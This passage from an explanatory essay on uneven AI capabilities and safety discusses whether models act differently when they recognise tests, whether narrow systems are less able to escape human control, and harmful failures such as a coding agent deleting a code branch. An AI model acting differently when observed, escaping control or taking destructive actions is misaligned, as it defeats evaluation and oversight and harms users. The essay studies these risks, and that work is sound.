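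This doesn't show that recognizing a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models' statements about being tested had limited effect on their behavior. It also cites a 2025 study of 25 models, in which only five differed by more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests when they appeared to be observed and when they did not. All of this earlier work was in English, so it may not apply to customers who write in Welsh.

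If an assistant did behave differently in tests, the company would have measured the assistant's success on a type of request that real customers never send. The company can avoid this problem by checking the assistant's answers to real customers, but only after launch.

### Is a narrow system safer?

One advantage of narrowness could be that the people a very uneven system depends on to fill its gaps can stop it when something is wrong. Morris and colleagues point out that a catastrophic act, such as a biological attack, rarely depends on a single skill, since it takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge. They therefore suggest tracking improvement in a system's weakest abilities as well as its strongest. Burden and Hernández-Orallo also expect broader systems to pose more risk, partly because someone has to establish their safety on more kinds of task.

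A system can do harm because it is good at one thing and bad at related things. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system that is very good at coding but has little awareness of context might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. Burden and Hernández-Orallo add that even a very incompetent system is dangerous if people rely on it, but they think its failures are easier to foresee than a highly capable system's.

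The two arguments are mostly about different dangers. Dependence on people makes a system less likely to escape human control, while missing skills make ordinary accidents more likely, so a narrow system could be safer in the first respect and more dangerous in the second.

For dependence to be a benefit, people must also know where the system is weak. If the support company's staff check every refund because they know the assistant makes mistakes with them, its weakness has led to more supervision. But if its excellent billing answers persuade them that it no longer needs checking, they will miss those mistakes. Morris and colleagues warn that users may overestimate a system's weakest abilities after seeing its strongest.

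Other AI systems, not only people, can fill the gaps in a narrow system's competence. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest possible specialists for high-stakes work and combining them into larger systems where necessary. Each specialist could score as extremely narrow on every index even if the combination needed very little human help. Anyone who relies on narrowness for safety therefore has to measure the whole combination.

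Which skill is weak also matters. Suppose two systems each succeed 95% of the time on three skills and 20% on a fourth. The first is weak at planning, and the second at noticing when an action would cause damage. If the skills are weighted equally, every index of breadth gives both systems the same score. But the first needs help with anything ambitious, while the second can carry out an ambitious plan without noticing the damage it causes.

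Morris and colleagues call for research on how measures of jaggedness relate to real-world risk. Such research would have to record how much harm each failure did as well as how often failures happened, because a success rate counts all failures equally. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents, one that fails because of a minor syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's code.
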